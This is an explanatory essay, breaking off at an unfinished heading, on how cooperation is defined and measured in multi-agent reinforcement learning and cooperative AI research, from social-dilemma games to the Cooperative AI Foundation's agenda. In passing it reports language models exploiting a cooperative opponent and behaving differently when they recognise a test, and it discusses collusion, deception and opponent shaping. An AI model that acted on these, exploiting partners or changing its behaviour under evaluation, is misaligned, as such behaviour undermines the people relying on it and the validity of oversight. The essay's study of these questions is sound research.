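| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |

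If the other player cooperates, Row now gets 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the other player defects, Row gets 5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Cooperation strictly dominates, so neither player has to trust the other to resist a temptation to defect. They also have nothing to bargain over, since both get the same payoff in every outcome.

Problems in which agents share a reward can still be hard. Two agents that meet in a doorway have to settle who goes first, and agents that trained together may have a convention that a new partner doesn't know. A shared reward also doesn't show which agent earned it. If one robot delivers eight parcels while another stands still, both receive a reward of 8, and the idle robot's learning algorithm may reinforce standing still. This looks like free-riding, although the two robots have no conflict of interest.

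A shared reward is a sensible model for the robots in one company's warehouse but a poor one for a buyer's software agent negotiating with a seller's, because the buyer and seller want different prices.

### Cooperative and defecting policies

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied pairs of agents that each learned to maximise their own reward. They objected that the Prisoner's Dilemma treats cooperation as a single move, whereas in most real dilemmas cooperating takes many steps, comes in degrees, and has to be learned. They therefore applied the words "cooperate" and "defect" to policies.

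Their definition of a dilemma uses four payoffs. R is what each player gets if both cooperate, and P is what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. A game is a social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

1. R > P, so mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
2. R > S, so mutual cooperation is better than being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation is better than taking turns to exploit each other.
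4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The third condition excludes the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the exploiter gets 7. The fourth ensures that players have some reason to defect, and it distinguishes the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken. The payoffs below for the first two games are the ones used earlier, and those for Chicken come from Leibo and colleagues.

| Game | R, P, S, T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
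|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 1, 0, 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3, 0, 1, 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 1, 0, −1.2, 0 | −1 | 1.2 |

A video game has no such payoff table, so Leibo and colleagues had to estimate one. In their game Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples, which are worth a reward of 1 each and reappear after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, so its only use is to remove a competitor. Leibo and colleagues treat frequent firing as defection and leaving the other agent alone as cooperation.

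They trained agents for 40 million steps in many versions of the game, varying how quickly apples reappeared and how long a hit agent stayed out of play. Agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer.

To sort the policies, the formal definition sets two thresholds on a measure of behaviour. For example, if a policy counts as cooperative when it fires in fewer than 5% of steps and as defecting when it fires in more than 20%, one that fires in 12% of steps is neither. In the experiment, however, Leibo and colleagues took their cooperators from the versions of the game that had produced peaceful agents and their defectors from those that had produced aggressive ones.

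They then had policies from the two sets play each other and averaged the rewards. As an invented example, suppose two cooperators collect 30 apples each, two defectors collect 15 each, and a defector collects 40 against a cooperator's 10. Then R = 30, P = 15, S = 10 and T = 40. These payoffs meet all four conditions, with both greed and fear, so this version of the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Most of the dilemmas Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering were of this type. Two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does.

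In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them catches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger when both are close enough. Hunting alone counts as defection. Depending on the settings, the estimated payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or a game of Chicken.

Some of the results would be hard to predict from a payoff table. Patience makes cooperation easier to sustain in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in both Gathering and Wolfpack, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily. Leibo and colleagues think this happens in Gathering because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. They attribute this to the difficult skill in each game, which is hitting a moving rival in Gathering and hunting together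 in Wolfpack.

An agent can therefore count as a cooperator in Gathering because its network is too small to learn to aim. The definition requires a joint gain, since R must exceed P, but sets no condition on why an agent behaves as it does. Whether an agent counts as a cooperator also depends on which behaviour the researcher chooses to measure. A researcher who took cooperation in Gathering to mean leaving some apples for the other agent might classify the same policies differently.

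### Language models in repeated games

A language model can play a game without being trained on it. A researcher describes the rules and payoffs in words, asks for a choice, adds the result to the text and asks again. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play each other this way, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The games came from six families of two-player games with two options each, and lasted ten rounds. The options were called F and J so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not influence the choice.

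A model's score was the total it earned divided by the most it could have earned if both players had played to its advantage. GPT-4 scored highest, with 0.854 overall and 0.871 in games related to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it was not necessarily the most cooperative.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Akata and colleagues examined most closely, mutual cooperation paid 8 each, mutual defection paid 5 each, and a lone defector got 10 while the cooperator got 0. One opponent was a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 began by cooperating, then defected in every remaining round. The table compares its result with what would have happened if it had kept cooperating:

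| GPT-4's choice in rounds 2 to 10 | GPT-4's total | Opponent's total | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect (observed) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Cooperate | 72 | 82 | 154 |

GPT-4 could have earned at most 100, so it scores 0.90 for defecting and would have scored 0.72 for cooperating. Cooperating would have scored higher than defecting on joint welfare.

When both players know that there will be ten rounds, constant defection is the only equilibrium, and a player who reasoned back from the last round would defect in the first. GPT-4 did not, so its play does not appear to be the product of such reasoning. Akata and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the final round, or when they varied the probability that the game would continue.

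To check whether the wording was responsible, they changed the order and names of the options and the unit of the payoffs (points, dollars or coins). In all but two of these variants, GPT-4 and the program cooperated with each other at most 10% of the time. However, GPT-4 started to cooperate again when the instructions mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

GPT-4 did worse in a coordination game in which two players prefer different options but earn nothing unless they choose the same one. When they match, the player who prefers that option earns 10 and the other earns 7. GPT-4 played against a program that alternated between the options, as people often do. It chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. Over ten rounds, that gives GPT-4 50 and its opponent 35, whereas taking turns would have given each 85. GPT-4 could predict the alternation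 correctly from the fifth round, but it did not use the prediction until the researchers had it state the opponent's next move before choosing its own.

Akata and colleagues had 195 people play ten rounds of each game against one of the two versions of GPT-4. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation was slightly more common with the version that predicted first, but people's average scores did not differ significantly. In the coordination game, predicting first raised both the rate of matching and people's scores.

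### Survival of a shared resource

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues measured cooperation by what happens to a group. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents run by the same language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, learn what the others caught, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses. A run lasts at most twelve months.

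Together, the agents can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons each. If each takes 12 tons instead, the stock falls from 100 tons to 40 and recovers to 80, then falls to 20 and recovers to 40. In the third month the agents empty the lake, having caught 32 tons each. Each would catch 120 tons in a year of sustainable fishing.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in this scenario and in two others with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a common pasture and one about factories polluting a river. Each model had five runs per scenario. The results for six of the models were as follows:

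| Model | Runs that lasted twelve months | Average months survived | Average total per agent (maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 |

With fifteen runs per model, GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus by only one run (8 to 7), so their order means little. The gap between the strongest and weakest models is much clearer. Llama 3 70B's agents used up the resource in the first month of every run, yet scored 90.7 out of 100 for equality because they had all taken similar amounts. Piatti and colleagues report several measures for this reason.

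They also tested how well cooperation withstood a selfish newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a norm, and then a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one successful run, the newcomer started with a large catch and reduced it after discussions with the others. In the original groups, agents overused the resource by about 22% more when they could not talk.

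In another test, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. They call this universalisation, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" Groups survived four months longer on average. But the sentence also included the sustainable limit, so knowing that number may have helped as much as the moral reasoning.

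Other results from the same experiments suggest that a resource can collapse because the agents could not work out the sustainable limit, as well as because they were greedy. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without a group, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on such questions also made the resource last longer.

Researchers still use the simulation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-governing agents in a GovSim commons. But Akata, Piatti and their colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier. Far more capable models have since replaced them, so the percentages above are not estimates for current systems.

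### Why a cooperation rate can mislead

In November 2025, Cecilia Elena Tilli, an associate director at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argued that "another round of Prisoner's Dilemma is unlikely to be helpful". In the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, she accepts that such games help illustrate the problem but denies that a model's cooperation in them is good evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world.

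One of her reasons is that weakly strategic models can choose the cooperative move without any strategic intention. A model that always picks the first option on a list, regardless of the payoffs, will have a cooperation rate of 100% if that option happens to be "cooperate". Akata and colleagues excluded several smaller models because they chose the first option more than 95% of the time. Tilli worries that such cooperation could be falsely reassuring, since it might disappear once models become better at pursuing goals.

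Framing can also change a model's choices in the same game. Lorè and Heydari (2024), cited by Tilli, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on four games, each set in five contexts such as a business meeting or a chat between friends. They ran every combination 300 times per model. GPT-3.5's choices depended more on the context than on the payoffs, and it often defected even in a game where cooperating was best for each player individually. GPT-4's choices depended more on the payoffs, but it made little distinction between the two games in which it almost always cooperated, or between the two in which it almost always defected. All three models cooperated more when the other player was presented as a friend.

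Tilli adds that models have probably read about the classic games during training, and that some behave differently when they recognise a test. She also points out that simple games are easy to score but unlike anything an agent will meet in practice. More complex games are more realistic, but they make it hard to separate willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability, as the GovSim results illustrate.

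These objections apply more to some experiments than others. Akata and colleagues used neutral names and varied the wording, so framing is less likely to explain their finding about GPT-4 than it would be to explain a single cooperation rate. Tilli expects models to improve, which should also make weak strategic ability less of a concern, but more capable models may be better at recognising a test.

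### Testing separate properties of agents

Tilli proposes to break cooperative behaviour down into properties of the agent and to study each in two ways. Some experiments would establish how a property affects what happens when agents interact. Piatti and colleagues' test of universalisation is her example. Others would measure how far a given agent has the property, using many different tasks so that the result doesn't depend on one game or one wording. Her list, which grew out of a workshop in 2025, has five groups:

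| Group | Examples of what a test would examine |
|---|---|
| Basic motivations | Whether the agent helps others at a material cost to itself, and whether it prefers to end up ahead of them |
| Modelling itself and others | Whether it can predict how others will respond and judge whom to trust |
| Communication and commitments | Whether it can make believable promises, and whether it keeps them when that is costly |
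| Norms | Whether it recognises and follows social norms, and whether it penalises those who break them |
| Strategy | Whether it pursues goals consistently, looks for Pareto improvements and resists exploitation |

Many of these properties can be either a capability (something the agent can do) or a propensity (something it tends to do). An agent may be able to deceive others but rarely do so. Tilli does not claim that the properties on her list are desirable, because their effects depend on the agent's other properties and on where people use it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives the example of punitiveness, which can support cooperation in some settings and lead to conflict in others.

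This approach treats cooperation as a capacity or disposition of an agent instead of a feature of the task, a move in a game or the survival of a resource. It would help to explain cases such as GPT-4 not returning to cooperation, because separate tests could examine whether the model fails to predict that its opponent will cooperate or predicts it correctly and takes advantage. Akata and colleagues ran a similar check by telling GPT-4 in advance that the opponent would defect only once. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, which suggests that a failure of prediction was not the cause.

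Tilli acknowledges that the results may depend heavily on how researchers define each property, and that overlooking or misunderstanding an important one might make earlier analysis obsolete. The properties overlap, and an agent may show one of them in some groups but not in others. Present models' propensities also come mainly from training to be helpful and harmless, so researchers may learn little from them about future agents trained for other purposes. She therefore still sees a use for simulated dilemmas in checking whether agents with known properties produce the predicted outcomes.

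A later version of the argument, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, which Tilli presented at a 2026 workshop, adds "interactive properties that only manifest in relation to other agents". Researchers can test whether an agent calculates a sustainable catch correctly by questioning it alone, but they need to observe it with a partner to learn how it treats that partner after a broken promise.

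## The definition that cooperative AI research adopted

The Cooperative AI Foundation, where Tilli works, supports a research field that got its name in 2020. Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, and seven co-authors at DeepMind began drafting an agenda for the field in August 2019 and finished it in December 2020 for the field's first workshop. They preferred the name "cooperative AI" to labels such as "multi-agent AI" or "game theory" because those labels left out the purpose of the research. Their definition of cooperation is closest to the economist's joint gain, although they also borrowed from biology, game theory and machine learning.

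### Opportunities to improve joint welfare

Dafoe and colleagues define a problem of cooperation as a situation in which agents have opportunities to improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. They define cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help people and machines find such improvements. They ask for a "technically precise, problem-defined scope" because they fear that people would otherwise use the name for related ideas such as aligned, trustworthy or beneficial AI.

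The definition requires both a possible gain and an obstacle to achieving it. One of the paper's examples is a driver who has stopped in a car park to wait for another car to pull out. The cars behind want to get past, and the waiting driver would gladly let them through if none of them took the space. Everyone could do better, but the drivers behind cannot make a believable promise to leave the space free.

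The definition is less precise about how to measure joint welfare. In a footnote, Dafoe and colleagues treat cooperation as a Pareto improvement over a worse possible outcome. Elsewhere they write of "some notion of social welfare" and ask what congestion charge would maximise human welfare. These standards can conflict, since a change that raises the sum of payoffs may leave one player worse off, and Dafoe and colleagues don't say whether such a change is an improvement. A researcher must choose both the agents and the welfare measure before the problem is well defined.

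### What the definition selects for study

The first game in the agenda's account of cooperative skills is a one-sided assurance game, in which only one player needs reassurance about what the other will do. Row and Column are researchers who must each choose between two problems, C and D. Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row is happy with either problem as long as Column works on it too.

| | Column works on C | Column works on D |
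|---|---|---|
| **Row works on C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row works on D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

If Row knows Column's payoffs, Row can see that Column does better with C whatever Row does. Row therefore chooses C as well, and each gets 1 in the only Nash equilibrium, (C, C). But suppose Row doesn't know what Column wants and believes that Column will choose C with probability p. Row's average payoff is then 1.1p − 0.1 from C and 1 − p from D, so Row chooses D if p is below about 52%. Column still chooses C, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5, although both wanted to work together.

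This situation lacks much of what other fields associate with cooperation. Neither researcher is tempted to cheat, and Row sacrifices nothing by choosing C when Column does. They don't need a contract, and they don't share a reward, since working together on D would give Row 1 and Column nothing. The situation is a cooperation problem only because both could do better than 0 and 0.5, and one missing piece of information prevents them from doing so.

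Dafoe and colleagues cite the 144 two-player games mentioned earlier as evidence that opportunities for joint gain are common. Each player can rank a game's four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 combinations. Swapping the names of either player's two moves doesn't create a new game, so the total is 576 / 4 = 144. Only 24 / 4 = 6 of these are pure-conflict games, in which one player's ranking is the exact reverse of the other's. In another 6, the two rankings are identical. In the remaining 132, the players agree about some outcomes and disagree about others.

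Players who rank outcomes in opposite orders can still reach a deal that benefits both if they can transfer payoffs. Suppose one outcome gives two players 10 and 0, and another gives them 9 and 8. The first player prefers the first outcome and the second player prefers the second. But if the second player can give the first 2 units, the second outcome becomes 11 and 6, which both prefer to 10 and 0.

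The count is better evidence about the list of games than about the world, because it gives every ranking equal weight and real situations don't arise at random. Dafoe and colleagues say only that they believe pure conflict is relatively rare in practice. A game can also involve some common interest without posing a cooperation problem. In many of the 132 games, the players would reach a good outcome without help, and only one of the 144 is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

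Dafoe and colleagues also examined which kinds of games researchers cite. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers on multi-agent situations into common interest, mixed motives and conflict. Around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They concluded that reinforcement learning researchers had neglected games in which cooperation is possible.

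They call the keyword method a rough proxy. Even in machine learning, fewer than half of multi-agent citations were to work on conflict. A citation of a poker paper may also reflect interest in its algorithm rather than in conflict. For example, researchers developed counterfactual regret minimisation for poker and later used it in mixed-motive games. Still, the analysis supports the narrower claim that machine learning researchers paid more attention to conflict than economists did.

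There was a practical reason for this. In a two-player game of pure conflict, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, so a designer can build a strong chess program without knowing whom it will play. Cooperation offers no such guarantee, because partners can each follow a rule that works well on its own but is incompatible with the other's. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports an experiment in which two copies of GPT-3.5 had to make way for emergency vehicles. Before special training, the models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. After researchers trained one to pull over to the right, following American rules, and the other to the left, following Indian ones, they failed in 31 of 40.

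### Several principals with preferences taken as given

A principal is a person or organisation that an agent acts for. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" coordination, between a principal and an agent that should do what the principal wants, from "horizontal" coordination, between principals whose preferences all count. They place horizontal problems at the centre of cooperative AI.

Dafoe and colleagues leave alignment, the vertical problem of giving an AI system the preferences its principal intends, largely outside the field. They regard pure common interest, which the person and the machine have if alignment succeeds, as an edge case among cooperation problems. Cooperative AI researchers take agents' fundamental preferences as given and study what the agents can achieve together.

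AI agents can be aligned and still fail to cooperate. Suppose that two firms each have a perfectly aligned agent, and that the agents face the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent defects, as its own firm would want, so the firms get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both agents cooperated. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes the general point that aligning agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge. Agents can also cooperate in pursuit of the wrong goal. For example, two robots might solve their horizontal problem by coordinating perfectly to raise a badly designed reward.

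The boundary between cooperative AI and alignment research is not sharp. Row in the assurance game has to find out what Column wants, so Dafoe and colleagues include learning preferences among the skills that cooperation requires. Alignment researchers study many of the same methods. Dafoe and colleagues also describe the relationship between a person and an AI assistant as a cooperation game, but one in which the person's wishes have priority.

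Taking preferences as given makes the problem easier to state, but it leaves no basis for objecting to a joint gain because of the preferences behind it. If two people both enjoy seeing a colleague embarrassed, arranging it improves their joint welfare. A researcher who wants to exclude this case has to discount that preference or count the colleague's welfare too, and the definition gives no reason to do either.

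### How the definition compares with the older ones

The definition that Dafoe and colleagues use resembles the economist's joint gain in content, though they do not say that they took it from economics. They write that economists are often interested in when people achieve "welfare-enhancing arrangements" or fail to, and they set nearly the same question for their own field. Their formal standard, Pareto improvement, is also the one economists use.

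Like the economist's definition, theirs does not specify how the parties achieve the gain. They suggest that AI could help set congestion charges, and they cite research that uses AI to design tax policy. A driver who stays home to avoid a charge has not helped anyone on purpose or signed an agreement with the other drivers, but if the result makes the drivers better off, it is the kind of improvement the definition is meant to include.

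They took examples and a long view of history from biology, describing life as a series of ever larger cooperative structures, from coalitions of genes to multicellular organisms and insect colonies. Their notion of "understanding" another agent also covers behaviour that natural selection has adapted to what others do, without deliberate reasoning. But they did not adopt biology's condition that a behaviour counts as cooperation only if it persists because it benefits another. In the assurance game, Column's choice of C helps Row, but Column would choose C anyway, so the benefit to Row doesn't explain the choice.

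Game theory supplied most of the analytical tools, including payoff tables, equilibria and repeated play. The agenda also includes binding agreements, but only as one means of cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues list four kinds of capability that help agents cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Enforceable promises belong mainly under commitment. Nash assumed that an umpire enforces agreements, whereas Dafoe and colleagues want researchers to work out how agents could make agreements enforceable, for example through reputation, contracts, trusted hardware or delegation to a third party.

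Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish commitments by whether they depend on what others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional promise to cooperate is useless to Row, because Column still gets more by defecting (5) than by cooperating (3). If Row is instead bound to cooperate if and only if Column does, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and so cooperates. Conditional promises by separate parties can together form a joint agreement. Dafoe and colleagues cite a compact among American states to award their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote. The compact binds a state only once enough others have joined.

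Later teaching material also combines economics and game theory. *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a section of the Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course, includes one reading about a mediator that can optimise social welfare and another that builds on formal contracts, an idea it attributes to economics.

Machine learning contributed mostly methods. Dafoe and colleagues want environments in which cooperative skills are "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable", and they treat a reward function as one way to represent preferences. The field still includes problems in which agents share a reward, at one end of a range that runs through mixed motives to pure conflict. Multi-agent researchers had discussed the change of emphasis toward mixed motives well before 2020. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that Kraus argued in 1997 for studying mixed-motive cooperation as well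 as pure common interest.

### From joint welfare to the benefit of all

The 2020 agenda defines cooperation so that better cooperation improves the welfare of the cooperating agents, but not necessarily that of everyone else. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large, widely shared increases in cooperative skill tend to benefit people broadly, and they devote several pages to ways this might fail, including collusion and coercion.

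Cooperative AI research was nevertheless concerned with society as a whole from the start. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish between an individual perspective, in which a researcher helps one agent achieve its goals among others, and a planner's perspective, in which the aim is the social welfare of a whole population. A designer of a negotiating assistant would usually take the individual perspective, and a designer of a voting system the planner's. In the abstract, they also ask how to channel cooperative capabilities to improve human welfare. Later changes in wording therefore mostly affect which of these ideas comes first.

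A 2021 comment in *Nature*, headed "Machines must learn to find common ground", brought the subject to a wider readership. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, another section of the course, describes the comment as a starting point for the field that presents cooperative intelligence as a central property AI should have.

Baumann's (2022) thesis, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, stays close to the original definition. He wrote that the goal was to equip AI systems to achieve "high joint welfare" in their interactions with others. He also called cooperative AI a new subfield of multi-agent learning concerned with mutually beneficial outcomes between AI systems or between AI systems and humans. This is narrower than the agenda, which also covers tools that help people cooperate with one another and states that the field is not equivalent to multi-agent research. Baumann's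 supervisors included Thore Graepel, one of Dafoe's co-authors.

Baumann's experiments illustrate the definition. He added a planning agent to games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. After each round, the planner could give the players extra rewards or punishments, which it learned to set by anticipating how each player would change its behaviour in the next learning step. The players initially cooperated with a probability of 25%. After 4,000 rounds with the planner, they learned to cooperate in every game he tested, whereas without it they tended to defect. In some games, they kept cooperating after he switched the planner off. In other games, cooperation required continued intervention, although the necessary rewards shrank over time.

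Such rewards work by making cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a bonus of 2.5 for cooperating, a player gets 5.5 by cooperating and 5 by defecting if the other cooperates, and 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting if the other defects. The players achieve a joint gain because someone changed their incentives, and neither needs to care about the other.

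Baumann judged outcomes by the sum of the players' rewards, although he also described the aim as mutual benefit. In his games the same outcome is best by both standards because, like Leibo and colleagues, he excluded games in which taking turns to exploit each other yields higher rewards than mutual cooperation. Without that condition, maximising the sum could lead a planner to encourage exploitation.

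The larger change came with the Cooperative AI Foundation, a $15 million foundation. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI, the agenda by Dafoe and colleagues led to its creation to support work on the problems the agenda described. The foundation's stated mission is to support research that improves the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all". It calls this benefit its fundamental concern and warns that some advances in cooperative AI may not be good for everyone. Dafoe and Graepel are among its trustees, so the new emphasis on benefit to all did not come from a rival group.

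The Foundation also defines cooperative capabilities as those that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments. It contrasts them with dual-use capabilities, which can also serve deception, manipulation or the disempowerment of others. The ability to read other agents' intentions, for example, could help an agent cooperate with them or deceive them. The Foundation therefore favours "differential progress", research that advances cooperative capabilities more than dual-use ones.

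The difference between the two standards can be written down. If S is the set of agents whose welfare counts and uᵢ is the payoff of agent i, one common measure of joint welfare is

W(S) = the sum of uᵢ for every agent i in S.

The 2020 definition leaves the choice of S to the researcher. Under "social welfare", S is everyone affected. Suppose two firms' driverless lorries can save fuel by travelling close together in a convoy. The figures below are invented.

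| Case | Change for firm A, firm B and other road users | Both firms gain? | Total rises? | Nobody loses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The convoy uses an empty road | +10, +10, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The convoy slows other traffic slightly | +10, +10, −5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The convoy blocks a busy junction | +10, +10, −30 | Yes | No | No |
| Both lorries pull over to let a long queue pass | −5, −5, +30 | No | Yes | No |

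If S contains only the two firms, the first three cases all count as successful cooperation and the last does not. If S contains everyone and we add up the payoffs, pulling over counts as successful cooperation but blocking the junction does not. "The benefit of all", read literally, is stricter than social welfare. It excludes the convoy that slows traffic slightly, and perhaps even the one on the empty road, which doesn't benefit other road users. The Foundation uses both phrases and doesn't choose between these readings.

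The change may have happened partly because a charity has to explain whom its money will help, while a researcher running an experiment has to choose a manageable number of agents. A definition that includes everyone affected is a better guide to whether research is worth funding, but it is much harder to apply than Baumann's sum of two players' rewards, because nobody can add up the welfare of everyone a negotiating agent might eventually affect.

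*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which the Foundation published in 2025, handles the difficulty differently. It describes cooperative AI as an emerging subfield that chiefly studies how to engineer AI systems to help solve cooperation problems. It then separates settings in which people want AI agents to cooperate from settings, such as markets, in which they want them to compete. When agents fail to cooperate in the first kind of setting, it calls the failure miscoordination if they have the same objective and conflict if their objectives partly differ. It calls unwanted cooperation collusion. The word "cooperation" is therefore neutral, and whether cooperation is desirable depends on the setting.

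This account keeps the economist's standard of failure. It defines conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that is not on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible. War usually qualifies, and so does overfishing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection at (1,1) is conflict because both players could have got 3 each. But one player exploiting the other at (5,0) is not conflict, because any outcome that is better for the victim is worse for the exploiter.

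More recent statements vary. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* describes the field as a way to realise the opportunities that interacting AI systems offer for human progress and to mitigate their distinct risks, without mentioning joint gains or cooperation problems. In 2026 the foundation described CoopEval, a framework for comparing mechanisms that support cooperation, on its home page as a way to find out what produces "mutually beneficial outcomes between AI agents". That phrase would fit easily into the 2020 agenda.

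### Cooperative intelligence

Dafoe and colleagues also use the term "cooperative intelligence" in the 2020 agenda, where they trace humanity's success to an increasingly general ability to solve cooperation problems, from personal disputes to arms control. They call for more research on "social intelligence", which they define as a group's ability to cooperate effectively. Their list of cooperative capabilities includes properties of hardware and institutions as well as the skills of individual agents. A legal system that enforces contracts could therefore improve a group's ability to cooperate without making any member more skilful.

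The Foundation describes cooperative intelligence as the skills required to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, and adds that "further research is required to fully conceptualise and define these skills". A fuller definition in circulation in the field is an agent's ability to achieve its own goals in ways that also promote social welfare, in many environments and with many kinds of partner. GPT-4 would score badly on this definition for its play against the program that defected only once, because GPT-4 kept defecting, which raised its own total but lowered the joint total.

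*Cooperative Agents* calls a formal definition of what makes an agent cooperative "tricky" and says that research on it continues. Students have to write their own definition, as formally as they can, in an exercise that the course describes as hard and exploratory. Later in the section, they answer again, using what they have learnt. The materials are current, since NataliaFA, a member of the Foundation's staff, announced a run of the course for July and August 2026.

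A definition of cooperation that required agents to put everyone's welfare first could describe systems that nobody would deploy. Students in the course imagine choosing between an AI assistant that always puts the common good first and one that puts its user first. The course suggests that most people and companies would want an assistant that negotiates good deals for them and protects their interests. It therefore focuses on agents that cooperate well and that people are likely to use.

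An example that the course uses for a different purpose shows another difficulty. Two friends want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. They can't talk before choosing. If they go to different concerts, both get 0. If they go to the same concert, the one who prefers that concert gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both chose at random, they would meet half the time and average 0.75 each.

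Suppose the friend who prefers Stravinsky knows that the other learns from experience, and chooses Stravinsky every time. The other never receives a reward for choosing Bach and learns to give in. Choosing a strategy for its effect on what another agent learns is called opponent shaping. The stubborn friend then gets 2 and the other gets 1 at every concert, so both do better than 0.75. Their total of 3 is the same as if they took turns.

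The stubborn friend therefore achieves its own goals and promotes social welfare, at least as measured by the sum. Many people would still hesitate to call it cooperative, because it gets its way by training its friend never to choose Bach. A cooperative disposition must involve more than raising the total. Requiring a fair division as well would separate the stubborn friend from one who takes turns, but researchers would have to agree on what is fair. The course says that opponent shaping could be a powerful tool for cooperative agents and that it carries risks.

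### A precise problem and a loosely bounded field

Newcomers to the field have complained that they find many descriptions of cooperative AI but no concise definition. The 2020 agenda alone offers several. One describes research that helps individuals improve their joint welfare, and another includes any AI research that can help solve problems of cooperation. The abstract lists building cooperative agents, building tools that foster cooperation, and doing AI research to learn about cooperation problems. A bargaining program, translation software and a simulation of tax policy could all count as cooperative AI. In *AI for Human Cooperation*, the sixth section of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, students repeat an exercise from the first section in which they define the field in their own words.

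Dafoe and colleagues anticipated the objection that their scope might seem too broad. They replied that a research field is a bet about where productive conversations lie, not just a bounded set of topics. Saying that biology is just applied chemistry, for example, explains little about why people study it. Their own bet was that AI researchers and researchers in the other sciences of cooperation were missing useful exchanges because they lacked a common goal, a shared vocabulary and deliberate efforts to bring their communities together.

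This is compatible with the demand for a precise scope, because joint welfare can define the problem while the field stays open to anyone whose work might help. Medicine, for example, includes chemists and nurses without requiring them to use the same methods. A narrow definition in 2020 might have excluded work on language translation or cryptography before anyone knew how useful it would be. The bet is also hard to evaluate, because the workshops, fellowships and foundation are evidence that the conversations are taking place, but not that they have produced better theories.

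A loose definition causes more trouble when people use it to make decisions. The Foundation assesses research by its importance, neglectedness and tractability, and considers a line of research important if it is likely to contribute to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all. Two reviewers who expect the same results from a proposal could still disagree about it because they mean different things by cooperative intelligence, and more evidence about the proposal would not resolve that disagreement.

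Researchers close to the field still define cooperation in other ways. *Collective cooperative intelligence*, which proposes closer ties between multi-agent learning and the study of complex systems, defines it as a group's ability to "successfully and voluntarily act together toward a common interest". This makes cooperation a capacity of the group, and "voluntarily" adds a condition that the 2020 agenda does not impose. A government that forces people to pay for a public good can solve their cooperation problem under the agenda's definition, but under this one, people who pay only because they are forced to have not cooperated.

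## Whether the reason for an act and its cost to the actor matter

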